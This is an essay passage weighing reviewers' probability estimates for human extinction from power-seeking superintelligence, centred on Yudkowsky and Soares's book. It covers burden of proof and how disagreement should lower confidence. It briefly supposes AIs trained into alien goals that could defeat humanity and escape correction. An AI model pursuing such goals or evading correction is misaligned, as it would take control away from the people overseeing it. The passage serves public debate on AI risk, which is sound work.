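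In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 in stages. His estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% within a year or so. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low".

Yudkowsky's confidence in the conclusion implies a level of confidence in each premise, even if he refuses to calculate it. According to Kraus, he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To be that sure of a conclusion with three premises, he would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, unless another argument also supports the conclusion.

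### Who has to prove it

Each side thinks the other has the burden of proof. Kraus calls 99.5% premature because nobody knows the answers to his three questions. In response to MacAskill's question about insufficient alignment work, one reader asked how anyone could be sure the work would be *sufficient*. *The title is reasonable* denies that sceptics have a moderate position to defend. It argues that everyone has to believe something wild, because either trends that have continued for a very long time suddenly stop, or they continue and something very strange happens.

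That is a fair reply to anyone who calls their own forecast the sensible default, but it doesn't make the two sides' claims equally demanding. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and someone who puts it at 99.5% both expect a strange future, but the second has ruled out nearly all the ways it might go well.

Much of this dispute disappears once you separate the evidence needed to claim that superintelligence would cause extinction from the evidence needed to justify building it. Bensinger compares building it to putting your family on a plane that has one chance in ten of crashing. A passenger who says the plane will certainly crash needs very good evidence for "certainly". The airline needs very good evidence that it won't, and can't sell tickets just because the passenger hasn't proved his case. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't justify their thesis, but he also thinks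 we should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers, which he says they aren't on track to justify. The possibility of extinction is therefore a good reason not to build superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that extinction would happen.

### What disagreement should do to confidence

Bentham's Bulldog lists several people he respects who are more worried than he is. Toby Ord puts the risk at about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at about a third. Including Bentham's Bulldog's own 2.6% and Yudkowsky's 99.5%, the average is about 33%, or about 16% without Yudkowsky. These averages are rough because the people weren't all estimating exactly the same thing, but they show how much one very confident person can change an average.

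Taking opponents seriously has a large effect on anyone near either extreme. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who starts at 1% and then decides there is a 90% chance that 1% is the right figure, a 2% chance that 30% is right and an 8% chance that zero is right. The new estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.08 × 0% = 1.5%,

which is half as high again. Someone who starts at 99.5% and gives a one in ten chance to an opponent's figure of 5% drops to about 90%, and the chance they give humanity goes from one in 200 to one in ten.

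You needn't give your opponents' view any weight if you can see exactly where they went wrong. If five friends add up a restaurant bill and one forgets the wine, they don't average their totals. Yudkowsky presumably thinks he is in that position after decades of arguing with people who disagree with him. But critics like Shlegeris and MacAskill have heard his arguments and think he is the one who left something out. No one can check who is right yet, because the answer depends on AIs that don't exist.

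Hardly any of these reviewers argue that a flourishing future is the best way to make paperclips. They disagree about what training will produce, how many chances people will get to correct it, and whether the AIs could win. Their dissent is a reason to be less confident in the title and in the premise that AIs will have alien goals. It gives little reason to doubt that some other future would serve such goals better than one with flourishing humans.

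Harms shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. But he says a non-expert who finishes their book as pessimistic as they are is probably making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial subject after reading a single book.
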